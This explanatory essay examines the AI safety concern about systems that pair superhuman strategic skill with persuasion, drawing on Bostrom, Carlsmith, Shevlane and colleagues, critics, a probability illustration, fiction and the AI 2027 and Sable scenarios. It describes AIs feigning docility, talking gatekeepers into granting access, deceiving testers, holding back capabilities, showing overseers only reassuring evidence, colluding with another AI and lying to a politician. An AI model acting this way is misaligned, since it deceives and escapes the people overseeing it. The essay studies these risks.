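# The safety concern about AI that is both a superhuman strategist and persuasive

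## What the worry says and what its terms mean

AI safety is the study of how artificial intelligence could do serious harm and how to prevent it. A recurring concern in the field is a single AI system that is better than any person at planning, forecasting or outmanoeuvring opponents and can also get people to do things. Those who hold this worry think such a system could pursue a goal that harms human interests and recruit humans to help.

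Either ability alone looks far less alarming. A chess program beats every human player but threatens nobody, because its skill is limited to chess. A persuasive chatbot with no plan may talk some users into bad decisions, but it does so without pursuing a larger goal. A system with both abilities could work out which steps lead to its goal and then act through people, which means getting them to carry out the steps it cannot take itself, such as renting a building or vouching for it in a meeting.

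The philosopher Nick Bostrom included both strategy and social manipulation in a list of machine "superpowers" in 2014. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, also groups strategy with persuasion, and defines an AI as having "advanced capability" if it outperforms the best humans at tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as political and military strategy and persuasion. Carlsmith also explains that game programs don't raise this concern because they lack what he calls strategic awareness. AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the best human players of the board game Go, makes plans and carries them out, but its model of the world contains only a Go board. It can't represent what would happen if it had more computing power or stopped people from switching it off, so it can't plan around those possibilities.

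### The terms

Strategic skill is the ability to choose actions that reach a goal against opponents or obstacles that respond. A shopkeeper uses it when she sets a price expecting the shop across the road to undercut her, but not when she adds up the day's takings, because the sum does not react. Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023), in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, list nine dangerous capabilities that developers should test for. One is political strategy, the social modelling and planning that an actor needs to gain influence among many other actors. They suggest that doing well in forecasting competitions on world affairs is one sign of it. Persuasion is a separate entry, and they expect the riskiest scenarios to combine several of the capabilities.

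Superhuman means better than the best people at a named task, and it implies nothing about other tasks. A pocket calculator, for example, is superhuman at long division. A claim that AI is superhuman at persuasion therefore needs to specify the task. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI beat experts at the task in its title. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026) judges persuasion as a whole and puts current AI somewhere between the median person and the median professional.

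Persuasion is changing what people believe or do by communicating with them, honestly or dishonestly. A friend who talks someone into seeing a dentist has persuaded them. Manipulation is persuasion that works by deceiving people, exploiting a weakness or otherwise bypassing their judgement, as when a parent plays on a grown child's guilt until the child cancels a holiday. Deception is causing a false belief in someone in order to gain by it, as when a seller swears to a buyer that a crashed car never had an accident. The parent may have manipulated the child without lying. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, likewise treat deception as a special case of manipulation and note that playing on emotions need not create a false belief. They also admit that manipulation and honest argument are hard to separate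 in practice, giving the example of a fitness coach who cites proven health benefits to a client and also shames the client's body.

Superpersuasion is persuasion clearly beyond what the most persuasive people can do. The nearest comparison, from *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), is an intelligent adult convincing a child to act against the child's own interest.

Writers disagree about how far beyond the best humans a system would have to go to count as superhumanly persuasive. The top tier of Linch's four-tier scale, "genuinely superhuman persuasion", requires only that a system be meaningfully better than people at the peak of their craft in several important respects. The scale in *levels of superpersuasion* goes further. It starts below a reasonably good salesman, rises past the charismatic leader to a "hypnotic" level, and ends at arbitrary behavioural control,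 where a noise from a loudspeaker could make a listener pick up an axe. Its author would be surprised if AI got beyond the lower part of the hypnotic level, which is roughly a charismatic leader who can address a very large number of people at once and tailor the appeal to each. Someone who denies that superpersuasion is possible may therefore be thinking of arbitrary behavioural control, while someone who expects it soon is thinking of a very good diplomat.

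A second ambiguity, over what counts as persuasion, causes at least as much trouble. Some writers include bribery, threats and the slow building of a relationship, while others mean only talk. El-Sayed and colleagues note that some scholars extend the word to every form of influence, including force, and that others reserve it for reasoned argument. They take a middle position that includes manipulation but excludes coercion. Linch's usage is broader than theirs in other ways, covering relationship-building, mass persuasion and the discovery of new ideologies. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, defines persuasion narrowly as giving people reasons that they can inspect and reject, and treats manipulation as something separate. A commenter on the essay *my brush with superhuman persuasion* objects to including bribery, on the grounds that superpersuasion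 is about scale and cost, and bribery does not scale because money runs out.

A remark by the economist Bryan Caplan, quoted in *levels of superpersuasion*, shows how this produces disagreement. Caplan is confident that no intelligence, however great, could find ten words that would make him kill himself. His claim is about a very short message and a very extreme act. A reader who is thinking of months of companionship, or of payment through an intermediary, can fully agree with him and still expect an AI to get people to do a great deal. The worry requires only that people act, by whatever means, so the broad sense of persuasion fits it better, although experiments on AI persuasion mostly measure the effects of talk.

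### The argument in five premises

Writers rarely set the argument out in full. Put as a list, it has five premises:

1. An AI can surpass people at a strategic skill that matters in the world.
2. It can get people to act as it wishes often enough.
3. The two abilities strengthen each other.
4. The AI, or whoever directs it, has aims contrary to other people's interests.
5. Existing checks would not stop it.

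If all five premises hold, the AI or its operator prevails at other people's expense. That conclusion depends on every premise except the third, which strengthens the argument by explaining why strategic skill and persuasiveness would be worse together than the sum of their separate effects.

Carlsmith's report is a good example of how to assess an argument with this structure. It has six premises about power-seeking AI in general, and Carlsmith estimates the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones are true, then multiplies them. In 2021 this gave about a 5 per cent chance of existential catastrophe by 2070, which Carlsmith raised to more than 10 per cent a year later. Each uncertain premise lowers the product, so someone who gave each of the four indispensable premises above an 80 per cent chance, given the ones before it, would give all four together only 41 per cent.

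The premises also come in degrees, and a weaker form of one can be offset by a stronger form of another. What counts as "often enough" in premise 2 depends on how strong the checks in premise 5 are. The essay *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* relies on this trade-off when it argues that an AI only somewhat more persuasive than gifted politicians could back many human proxies, drop those who fail and put its effort behind those who advance.

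Critics most often dispute premise 2, that AI can get people to act. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, accepts that AI persuades better than expert humans in studies but denies that this advantage appears in elections or on social media. Simon's related objection is that winning an argument is easy, getting someone's attention is difficult, and changing a settled opinion is harder still. Neither disputes premise 1, that AI could become a superb strategist.

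*AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, challenges premise 1. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the forecasting group AI Futures Project disputes six of the essay's theses. One is that superintelligence lies "somewhere between meaningless and impossible", which would rule out the strongest forms of premise 1. Another is that control is enough even without alignment, because people could keep an AI in check by restricting what it can do, whatever its aims, which contradicts premise 5.

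The programmer Maciej Cegłowski objects to four of the premises in a talk published as Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016). He says that Stephen Hawking, despite his intelligence, could not have talked a cat into a cat carrier. This counts against premises 2 and 3, since it suggests that a better mind is not necessarily more persuasive. The comparison is weak because cats do not understand speech, while people converse with AI systems every day. But this weakness does not undermine Cegłowski's more general point that, if the gap between two minds is large enough, nothing guarantees that the cleverer one can think like the other. He challenges premise 5 with the example of Australian soldiers who went after emus with machine guns in the 1930s and failed to defeat them. He also disputes premise 4, arguing that complex minds probably have complex motives, and cites a former roommate, the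 smartest person he ever met, who lay around playing World of Warcraft.

*levels of superpersuasion* objects to premise 3 for a different reason. A chess program far better than any human will still lose to a mediocre player if it has only half its pieces, and an AI that can only send text may be in a similar position, with more intelligence than it has means to use. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* reports an objection to premise 5 from a conversation and then tries to answer it. The objector holds that there is something like an efficient market for power. Unlike software, which stays broken once an attacker finds the flaw, people notice strange events, adapt and push back, so anyone who starts to gather power faces competition from everyone else who wants it.

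### Misalignment and misuse

Premise 4 covers two very different situations that have the same outcome. A misaligned AI pursues aims that its developers and users did not intend. Misuse is when people cause harm by directing an AI system that follows their instructions.

The essay *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* illustrates the misaligned version with a busy politician who relies on an AI that has repeatedly been right. The politician once dismissed its concerns about an infrastructure bill, and the state ended up paying $40 million for emergency repairs. Now the AI falsely reports that a longtime adviser is secretly undermining the politician. It uses the same helpful tone as when it gave good advice, and a think-tank study and a flood of constituents' emails seem to confirm the claim, though the AI produced much of this material itself.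 The politician has no special reason to check this claim rather than any other. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* describes how a system might use such influence to push for more data centres and less regulation of AI, which would increase its power.

In the misuse version, a campaign, a fraudster or an intelligence service supplies the aim, and an obedient AI with no hostile aim of its own does the planning and persuading. The possible abuses Simon lists, including steering votes, recruiting for cults and swindling people out of money, are things people already do to one another. The politician's story would run the same way if the AI were misused, and the essay that tells it allows for a foreign state tampering with the AI's training to give it a secret loyalty.

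The distinction matters because some objections apply to only one version of the worry. Cegłowski's idle roommate is a reason to doubt that a clever machine would seek power, but not that a clever dictator with a machine would. *levels of superpersuasion* observes that human persuasion often involves an exchange, and that an AI has no money or social standing of its own to offer. Its operator, however, may have plenty of both. The two versions also call for different remedies. Shevlane and colleagues ask for strong controls against misuse and, separately, for strong assurance that a model behaves as its developers intend. A model that followed every instruction perfectly would provide that assurance but make controls against misuse more urgent.

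In the Conversations with Tyler interview *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025), Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, described a case that fits neither version. A model talks with the whole world, learns from it continually, and subtly convinces people of something without anyone intending it. He thought this was scarier and more interesting than a bad actor with an AI or an AI that intentionally takes over. The host, the economist Tyler Cowen, replied that as a professor he found people pretty hard to persuade. Altman's case omits premise 4 and does not need a strategist. It is closer to what Shevlane and colleagues call structural risk, meaning harm that depends mainly on how an AI system interacts with larger social forces. They leave such risk outside their study.

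### Altman's forecast of 2023

Altman made the best-known statement on the subject two years before that interview. In a post of 25 October 2023, which Tadepalli reproduces, he predicted that AI would become superhuman at persuasion long before it became superhuman at general intelligence, and said this might lead to "some very strange outcomes". He did not explain what he meant by "strange" (Fox News, 2023).

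The order matters because it determines how much persuasion would add to an AI's other powers. A system that is brilliant at everything may have many ways to pursue its goals besides persuading people. A system that persuades superbly but cannot yet run a laboratory or a factory depends on humans for nearly every physical step, and would have to persuade them to take it. Tadepalli describes the fear that an AI could convince people to act on its behalf before it can act in the world on its own. Early persuasion would also reach the people supposed to supervise AI while they are still deciding what it may do.

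One commenter on *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* doubts the order Altman expects, and guesses that superhuman mathematics will come long before superhuman persuasion. The commenter reasons that persuading others has long affected how well humans survive and reproduce, so evolution has probably made people good at it, while mathematics has no such history. The commenter is unsure, since language models already argue rather well. Another reader asks what an AI would do with its influence if it could persuade anyone but could not keep civilisation running without humans. The reply is that it would convince everyone that the alignment problem was solved, then speed up work on robots that could replace humans.

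## Why the two abilities are thought more dangerous together than apart

The best-known source for premise 3, that strategic skill and persuasiveness strengthen each other, is Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Bostrom lists them among six abilities without singling them out as a pair. The case for linking them comes partly from the uses he describes for each and partly from later writers.

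### Bostrom's six superpowers

Bostrom asks what an AI would have to be good at to take control of the world against opposition. He names six tasks, and an AI that does one of them well enough has the matching "superpower":

- intelligence amplification, or making itself more intelligent
- strategizing, which covers planning, forecasting and setting priorities so as to reach a distant goal and overcome intelligent opponents
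- social manipulation, or modelling people and using rhetoric and manipulation to win their support
- hacking, or finding and exploiting security flaws in computer systems
- technology research, for example into weapons or surveillance
- economic productivity, or doing intellectual work that earns money

*Superintelligence 8*, a post for an online reading group on the book, says that "well enough" means substantially exceeding the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation. Bostrom sets that standard only for intelligence amplification, technology research and economic productivity. For strategy, persuasion and hacking, he compares the AI with the people it is up against, such as its strategic rivals, the people it wants to influence and computer security experts. An AI could therefore meet his standard for both strategy and persuasion without exceeding the combined abilities of humanity.

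Bostrom's takeover scenario has four phases. Researchers first build an AI that depends on their help. It then becomes better than they are at AI design and improves itself until it has all six of the abilities he calls superpowers. In the third phase, covert preparation, the AI uses its strategizing ability to work out a long-term plan, hides how capable it has become and pretends to be docile. It also uses social manipulation in this phase. If the developers have confined it to an isolated computer, it can talk its gatekeepers into giving it internet access, and afterwards it can recruit people to serve as its "legs and hands". Bostrom thinks a single pliable accomplice would probably be enough to complete this phase. In the last phase the AI acts openly, because it no longer needs anyone's consent.

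Persuasion is not essential in this story. At both points, Bostrom offers hacking as an alternative, which the AI might use to break out of its confinement or to take over robots and automated laboratories. It might also buy services. He retells a scenario by the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky in which the AI relies mainly on superhuman science and needs only one human helper, who could be anyone it can pay, blackmail or fool. Bostrom remarks that people all over the world demonstrate the necessary skill every day.

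He comes closest to treating the two abilities as a pair when he discusses what an AI could eventually reach from a limited starting point. He writes that an AI could use strategizing and social manipulation together to obtain the other four superpowers. For example, a good strategist might arrange to be the system that programmers choose to improve. But he is describing an AI with no competitors. Premise 5 concerns whether real rivals and institutions would leave such an AI alone.

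Bostrom's argument starts from the claim that a fairly small increase in brain size and complexity led to human dominance. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, in a review that *Superintelligence 8* quotes, replies that the much larger increase that came before humans brought no comparable gain in power. He asks whether a supercomputer might be to people what an elephant is to a mouse. Elephants have far bigger brains than mice but don't control their lives. His objection doesn't rule out an AI coming to control people, but it means that anyone who expects this has to explain how intelligence would lead to control.

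### Strategy and persuasion in later lists

Carlsmith's 2021 definition of "advanced capability" covers scientific research, engineering and hacking as well as strategy and persuasion. An AI need excel at only some of these, so it could meet the definition through engineering and hacking alone. Carlsmith deliberately set the bar low and accepts that some systems above it might not be very threatening. He also allows the "system" to be many smaller interacting systems. A planning program and a separate persuasive chatbot could therefore count as one AI with both abilities, without anyone having to build a single model that excels at everything.

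Shevlane and colleagues list nine dangerous capabilities, two of which concern strategy. One is political strategy, and the other is long-horizon planning, which includes adapting to unexpected obstacles and adversaries, and doing so in new settings without much trial and error. An AI that needs people's help in secret can't practise on them, because a clumsy first attempt would warn them.

Shevlane and colleagues also note that a model may not need every capability itself, because the user, other people such as crowdworkers, or other AI systems can supply a missing one. For example, a model with money that is good at strategy but not persuasion could hire a persuasive person. The researchers don't say which combination of capabilities is worst, and they ask for further research on the question.

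Others have since discussed the two abilities together. TakeOverBench's *AI takes over using persuasion and manipulation* describes an AI that combines social engineering with long-term planning, and presents this as one of many ways a takeover could happen. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* covers misuse by governments. It summarises an essay by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, who names four technologies that autocracies could use to oppress their citizens. Two are years of personalised propaganda and an AI strategic adviser, a "virtual Bismarck"; the others are autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. He would ban democracies from using mass propaganda on their own people, but does not call for an outright ban on the adviser.

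None of these writers shows that combining strategy with persuasion is more dangerous than combining it with, say, hacking. The case for this pair rests on four ways one ability could make the other more useful.

### Getting help, and knowing whom to ask

To act in the physical world, an AI needs either machines it can control or people who will help. Carlsmith lists four ways of obtaining human labour: payment, promises (such as wealth, power or health), persuasion and coercion. To get money, an AI might steal, invest, sell products and services, or gain influence over wealthy people. Many of these methods require someone to agree, even when the AI pays. A seller has to find a buyer, and an employer has to convince a worker that the job is genuine. Gaining access can also require agreement, because someone who holds a key, a password or the authority to sign can grant access that planning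 alone cannot.

How useful this is to an AI depends on how much of the world's work people still do. Carlsmith points out that automated factories, laboratories and vehicles would be easier for an AI to control than ones that need human labour, which is why the order in Altman's forecast matters.

Strategy, in turn, makes persuasion more effective. Suppose a bill's passage depends on three undecided legislators out of a hundred. A lobbyist who knows who they are, what each wants and when each will decide needs to persuade only three people. A more charming lobbyist who spends the month on the leader of the opposition may achieve nothing. Shevlane and colleagues call the first lobbyist's kind of skill political strategy.

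Strategic skill also includes choosing when to act. Carlsmith describes how a misaligned system with long-term aims might keep behaving well long after its release because an open bid for power was not yet worth the risk of detection. It might make that bid only once other events had weakened the people who could stop it. Good strategy also reduces the number of requests an AI has to make, which leaves fewer for anyone to report. These arguments assume that an AI can predict people and politics well enough to choose correctly, and that assumption needs separate evidence.

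### Trust earned by results

Strategic skill can make an AI persuasive by giving it a record of success, even if its prose is dull. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* argues that people will have good reasons of their own to believe the AI, so its persuasion should not be imagined as a salesman's pitch. The politician in its story is likely to accept the false report about the adviser because anyone could see that the AI's earlier advice had worked, and that record lends credibility to a claim that is much harder to check.

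The essay describes other pressures that would strengthen this effect. The politician's colleagues consult the same AI and so tend to agree with it. An official who double-checks everything works more slowly and may fall behind one who doesn't. The AI may not have to lie, since it can draw attention to some of the evidence and leave out the rest. The essay predicts that such an AI could convince people of claims somewhat outside what those around them would normally accept, but not that 1+1=3.

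This argument is about incentives, but the essay's evidence is mostly about adoption. In January 2026, for example, the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced that the chatbot Grok would join Google's AI on the Pentagon's network. Officials will therefore have the chance to defer to an AI, but they may not do so on matters they can't check. Deference is also often sensible. A patient who trusts a doctor with a good record is usually better off, and trust in a reliable AI does harm only when the AI errs or when it, or whoever directs it, has bad aims.

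In November 2026, whether people should defer to AI became a public dispute among AI companies. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for the news site Axios that some Anthropic employees had come to agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. As Mills describes the reasoning, it would be irrational, and perhaps wrong, for people to keep control once an AI had proved better than anyone at curing diseases or averting disasters. Supporters compare this with letting self-driving cars take over once statistics show that they are safer than human drivers.

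Mills also collected remarks by Amodei, who said of "life-critical, safety-critical cases" in a February interview that "we really want to turn it over" to AI. Amodei had also said that there would be many cases where people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that society should not accept a "handover" to AI, and Altman called for people to keep agency over the future. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told Mills that expecting a handover was extremely common among people who work on AI safety, though not all of them welcomed it.

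An Anthropic spokesperson answered that Amodei had often publicly advocated human control of AI and that the company trains its Claude models not to undermine human oversight. Amodei also replied on the day of the report. In *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, Castro (2026) reports that he called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, and wrote that AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes. He distinguished between an AI that governs society, which he opposes, and an AI that completes a task from beginning to end, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. In *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, Mills (2026) reports that he also accused rival executives of repeating slogans such as "human control and agency" without doing anything different in their products.

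Axios stood by its report. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) notes that Amodei's post did not address his previous remarks on the topic. Castro writes that Amodei pointed to essays and interviews in which he had defended democratic oversight. Both accounts can be true if he cited those but did not address the remarks Mills had quoted.

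The dispute is limited evidence about deference. It shows that people close to the technology expect others to hand decisions to AI because of its results, and that some of them approve. Nobody in the dispute claimed that an AI had persuaded anyone of this view, so the handover they were arguing about would not require a persuasive AI.

The comparison with cars also works only where people can count the outcomes. Crashes are easy to count, but it is hard to say how often an adviser has been right about which officials are disloyal. Amodei's distinction between governing and completing a task does not remove this difficulty, because some tasks produce more than people can readily check. According to the Straits Times, Anthropic said that Claude wrote more than 90 per cent of its codebase in September. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro quotes, fears that within five to twenty years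 people will no longer understand finance, politics or science. If he is right, people will have to take an AI's word on far more matters.

### The people who approve

Many proposals for keeping AI safe depend on a person who can say no, such as an engineer who must approve a risky action or a manager who must approve a release. A sufficiently persuasive AI could try to win that person over. Bostrom's gatekeepers are the standard example. Yudkowsky tried out the idea in the early 2000s in text role-plays where he played a confined AI. Some of the volunteers playing its gatekeeper agreed to let it out, although the participants kept the transcripts private. Shevlane and colleagues include winning over an engineer among the ways a model might escape from its developer's computers.

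An AI can influence whether people approve it without arguing for approval. Shevlane and colleagues want test results to guide decisions about training and releasing a model, and suggest that an outside auditor or regulator might have to approve some of those decisions. Carlsmith explains why good results may mislead the people making them. A system that understands how its developers want it to behave can behave that way during testing, whatever its aims. Training can make this worse, because penalising a system for lying may teach it to avoid only the lies that people would detect. Carlsmith contrasts spotting a child's lies with spotting those of an adult much cleverer than oneself. He does not predict that people will be fooled, and thinks other AI systems might help them detect deception.

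Persuasiveness makes two of the five premises more likely. It supports premise 2 because it helps an AI get people to act, and premise 5 wherever a check depends on somebody's judgement. Anyone who multiplies the premises' probabilities, as Carlsmith does, therefore has to estimate how well existing checks would work against an AI that is already persuasive. A check that does not depend on anyone's judgement, such as a machine with no network connection, is less vulnerable, at least until somebody has the authority to connect the machine.

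### A worked illustration

Simple arithmetic shows when the two abilities together add more risk than the sum of what each adds alone. The numbers are invented for illustration.

Suppose a plan has ten steps, each of which needs the consent of one particular person. If each person has a 50 per cent chance of agreeing, the whole plan has about a 0.1 per cent chance of succeeding (0.5 to the tenth power). If better persuasion raises each person's chance of agreeing to 90 per cent, the plan's chance of succeeding rises to about 35 per cent.

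With better planning alone, each person still has a 50 per cent chance of agreeing, but the planner finds three suitable people for each step and can ask them in turn. All three refuse 12.5 per cent of the time (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5), so each step succeeds 87.5 per cent of the time and the whole plan 26 per cent of the time. With both improvements, each person has only a 10 per cent chance of refusing, so all three refuse once in a thousand times and the plan succeeds 99 per cent of the time. Persuasion alone raised the plan's chance of success by about 35 percentage points and planning alone by about 26, a total of 61, while the two together raised it by about 99.

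Now suppose that a refusal is dangerous. Each one carries a 30 per cent chance that the person exposes the plan and ends it. If p is the chance that a person agrees, a step with three candidates now succeeds with a probability of

p + 0.7(1 − p)p + [0.7(1 − p)]²p

where the three terms stand for a yes from the first, second and third person. This gives 73.6 per cent for the unpersuasive planner and 96.7 per cent for the persuasive one. Over ten steps, planning alone falls to 5 per cent and both abilities together to 72 per cent. Extra candidates are of little use to a planner who collects many refusals on the way to each yes. Persuasion makes refusals rarer, and so makes it safer to have a second and third person to turn to.

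| Chance that the plan succeeds | Ten steps | Ten steps, with exposure | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither improvement | 0.1% | 0.1% | 3% |
| Better persuasion only | 35% | 35% | 59% |
| Better planning only | 26% | 5% | 51% |
| Both | 99% | 72% | 99.5% |

The last column, which leaves out exposure, shows the limits of premise 3. With five steps, persuasion alone adds 56 points and planning alone adds 48, for a total of 104, but both together add only 96. The joint gain is smaller because either ability alone already takes the planner more than halfway, and no plan can succeed more than 100 per cent of the time. Without exposure, the joint gain exceeds the sum of the separate gains only for plans of six or more steps. With exposure, it also does so at five steps, where the joint gain is 82 points and the separate gains total 74.

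How much the two abilities reinforce each other depends on the length of the plan and on how much a refusal would damage it. A fraudster who needs one victim to make one payment can do harm through persuasion alone and gains little from brilliant strategy. A long conspiracy that has to stay secret needs both strategy and persuasion. Each additional person whose approval an AI needs lengthens the plan, which hurts a system with only one of the abilities more than a system with both.

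The calculation assumes independence, meaning that knowing one person's answer doesn't help predict another's. But real people talk to each other and refuse for similar reasons. If all three candidates at a step always gave the same answer, asking the second and third would add nothing, and the chance of success with planning alone would fall back to 0.1 per cent. Dependence can also help the planner, because a well-known first investor makes the next one easier to win. If everybody followed the first person's answer, even a planner with neither improvement would succeed half the time. The example also treats better planning only as having more people to ask. A good strategist might instead find a route with five stets where others saw ten, which by itself would raise the persuasive planner's chance from 35 to 59 per cent.

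### Whether slight superiority is enough

One argument is that an AI planner that is slightly superhuman at persuasion could gain political power by backing many human proxies. People have taken over countries before, so the AI would not need to discover a new method, and with many proxies it could succeed even if most of them failed. If each proxy had a 2 per cent chance of reaching high office and their outcomes were independent, fifty proxies would give a 64 per cent chance that at least one got there.

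The argument addresses two historical objections. One is that even dictators never held complete power, because they had to work with the people and interests around them. The reply is that twentieth-century dictators could still order their subjects to build whatever the military needed, and that this much power would be enough for an AI that intended to do without people later.

The other objection is that Lenin, Hitler and Napoleon were lucky to live when they did. The author answers that Lenin failed for years until a war gave him his chance, and that an AI could also wait. Lenin and Hitler both wrote about their plans long before carrying them out. The author takes this as a sign of skill, since such explicit ambition is rare in the general population but much less rare among dictators. This is weak evidence, because it leaves out people who had the same ambition and failed. But the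 argument only requires that skill improve the odds slightly, since even that would benefit an AI with many proxies.

The proxies themselves are a greater difficulty. A politician who has reached the top with an AI's help may stop listening to it, as politicians sometimes drop the donors who paid for their rise. The fifty careers would also not be independent, because if journalists revealed that an AI was secretly behind one candidate, they would look for others, and a single discovery could end many careers.

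One reader of the argument imagines a version in which the AI needs much less strategic skill. A likeable AI, not necessarily a clever one, attracts several talented people who would never otherwise have worked together. They trust one another because they all trust the AI, and they begin to seek power on its behalf, perhaps without being asked, doing most of the planning themselves.

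## The same pairing in fiction and in safety scenarios

Novelists and film-makers paired strategic skill with persuasion decades before AI researchers began listing them as dangers. In each of the seven works below, a machine that plans well gets something from people that it could not easily take by itself.

| Work | What the machine is superhumanly good at | How it gets people to act | What they give it |
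|---|---|---|---|
| Robert Heinlein's novel *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress* (1966) | Mike, the computer that runs a penal colony on the Moon, calculates a revolution's chances and plans it | It befriends three conspirators and addresses everyone else as an invented human leader, Adam Selene | Friendship, and the leadership of their revolution |
| Stanley Kubrick's film *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968) | HAL runs a spaceship, supposedly without ever making an error | It falsely reports that a part is about to fail | They leave the ship, where HAL can kill one astronaut and lock out the other |
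| William Gibson's novel *Neuromancer* (1984) | Wintermute assembles and steers a team for a heist | It has the hacker Case's damaged nerves repaired, threatens to undo the repair, and appears to him as people he knows | A break-in and a password that free it from its built-in limits |
| The online novella *Friendship Is Optimal* (2012) | CelestAI excels at nearly everything, including improving itself | It offers each person a tailor-made life in a virtual world of talking ponies | Consent to a scan that copies their minds and destroys their brains |
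| Alex Garland's film *Ex Machina* (2014) | Ava, a robot, reads and outwits the two men who study her | She makes the programmer Caleb fall for her and distrust her maker | He reprograms the locks |
| The television series *Westworld*, first season (2016) | Maeve, a robot in a theme park, reads and commands others | She threatens and charms two technicians | Higher intelligence and a way out |
| The last two *Mission: Impossible* films (2023 and 2025) | The Entity predicts its opponents' moves and fakes digital information | It imitates a trusted voice, employs a human agent and attracts a cult | The agent hunts for the key to its source code, and followers infiltrate governments |

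These machines depend less on eloquence than one might expect. HAL's most effective message is a routine fault report about an antenna part. The astronauts act on it because computers of HAL's model have a perfect record. The politician in the previous section's example would believe a false report about an adviser for the same reason. HAL later begs the surviving astronaut not to disconnect it, but fails to persuade him. Wintermute mostly pays and threatens people, so it is persuasive only in the broad sense of the word.

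*Friendship Is Optimal* comes closest to depicting an AI that relies only on persuasion. CelestAI's programmer has forbidden it to upload people without their consent, so it works out what would make each person agree.

Mike is the sympathetic case. The colonists want independence and Mike helps them win it, although most of them never learn that Adam Selene is a computer. From the colonists' point of view, premise 4, that the AI or its operator has aims contrary to other people's interests, is false, but it is true for the governments of Earth, which Mike bombards with rocks from the Moon's cargo catapult.

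Fictional AIs are often weaker strategists than they seem. In *Neuromancer*, Wintermute tells Case that it is better at improvising than at planning. In *Ex Machina*, Ava defeats two men in a remote house, one of whom is often drunk, and a clever human prisoner might have done the same. At the end of the first season of *Westworld*, Maeve learns that someone else planned her escape and wrote the plan into her code.

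Other stories leave out persuasion. In Ambrose Bierce's "Moxon's Master" (1899), an inventor checkmates the chess-playing machine he built, and it kills him. The machine persuades nobody and is not the better player. The American defence computer in D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966) joins forces with its Soviet counterpart and rules by threatening to fire nuclear missiles. It doesn't need to persuade anyone, because its makers gave it control of the missiles at the start. The military computer in the film *WarGames* (1983) is only playing a game when it runs a simulation that officers mistake for a real Soviet attack, and it stops when it concludes that nobody can win.

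### Scenarios written as warnings

Two recent stories by people who work on AI risk are meant to be taken more seriously. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, as its AI systems improve. An early system, Agent-3, gives the company strategic advice. The staff are sceptical at first but defer to it more as its short-term decisions turn out well.

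Its successor, Agent-4, has aims of its own and relies mainly on strategy. It stays in its data centre because it expects to gain more by being useful than by trying to escape. It holds back on research that might expose it and plans to make the next system, Agent-5, loyal to Agent-4 instead of to the company. OpenBrain's safety researchers notice warning signs, and a whistleblower leaks their memo to the *New York Times*. A committee of company and government representatives then votes 6–4 to go on using Agent-4.

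Agent-4's persuasiveness has little to do with the vote. The evidence against Agent-4 is circumstantial, a Chinese competitor is two months behind, and human executives argue for continuing. AI 2027 has a second ending that branches off at this decision, in which the company slows down and people stay in control.

Persuasion matters more once Agent-5 arrives. It can tell which evidence would alarm the committee and which would reassure it, and makes sure that only the reassuring kind appears. Soon it is advising members of Congress, cabinet officials and military leaders, most of whom talk to it for hours every day. It slants its advice and brokers favours, for example by mentioning that a certain senator might cooperate in return for something she wants. Its strategic skill shows mostly in its restraint. It could perhaps stage a coup, but people might still manage to switch it off, so it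 works within the existing political system.

In 2028 Agent-5 convinces American commanders that China is building terrifying new weapons, while China's AI makes the same argument about America in Beijing. Both countries let their AIs direct a huge military and industrial build-up. The two AIs have secretly agreed to support each other against humans, and they persuade both governments to replace them with a joint successor. In 2030 the successor kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

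The story does not depend on superhuman persuasion. *AI 2027* says in a note that its plot would still make sense if Agent-5 were only as good at politics, strategy and charisma as a typical corporate lobbyist. It deliberately avoids showing Agent-5 type a message that turns a loyal citizen into a traitor because, it says, even a superintelligence might not be able to do that to an ordinary person. The plot does require Agent-5 to be superhuman at research and engineering, which makes its advice worth having and eventually gives it factories and weapons. The scenario therefore gives more support to the idea that people would come to rely on a useful AI than to the idea that strategy and persuasion are an especially dangerous pair.

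The second story takes up the middle of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In the plot, as summarized in SuperSummary's study guide, a company called Galvanic runs its new AI, Sable, overnight on hard mathematical problems. Sable decides that it could accomplish more without its restrictions. It solves some of the problems in a way that will lead the next day's training to reinforce the habits of thought it wants to keep.

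Sable also shows strategic skill by holding back what it can do. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which compares the book with a video version, quotes the passage in which Sable could prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem that was still open when the book came out. Sable chooses not to because a proof would earn it "more attention than it wants".

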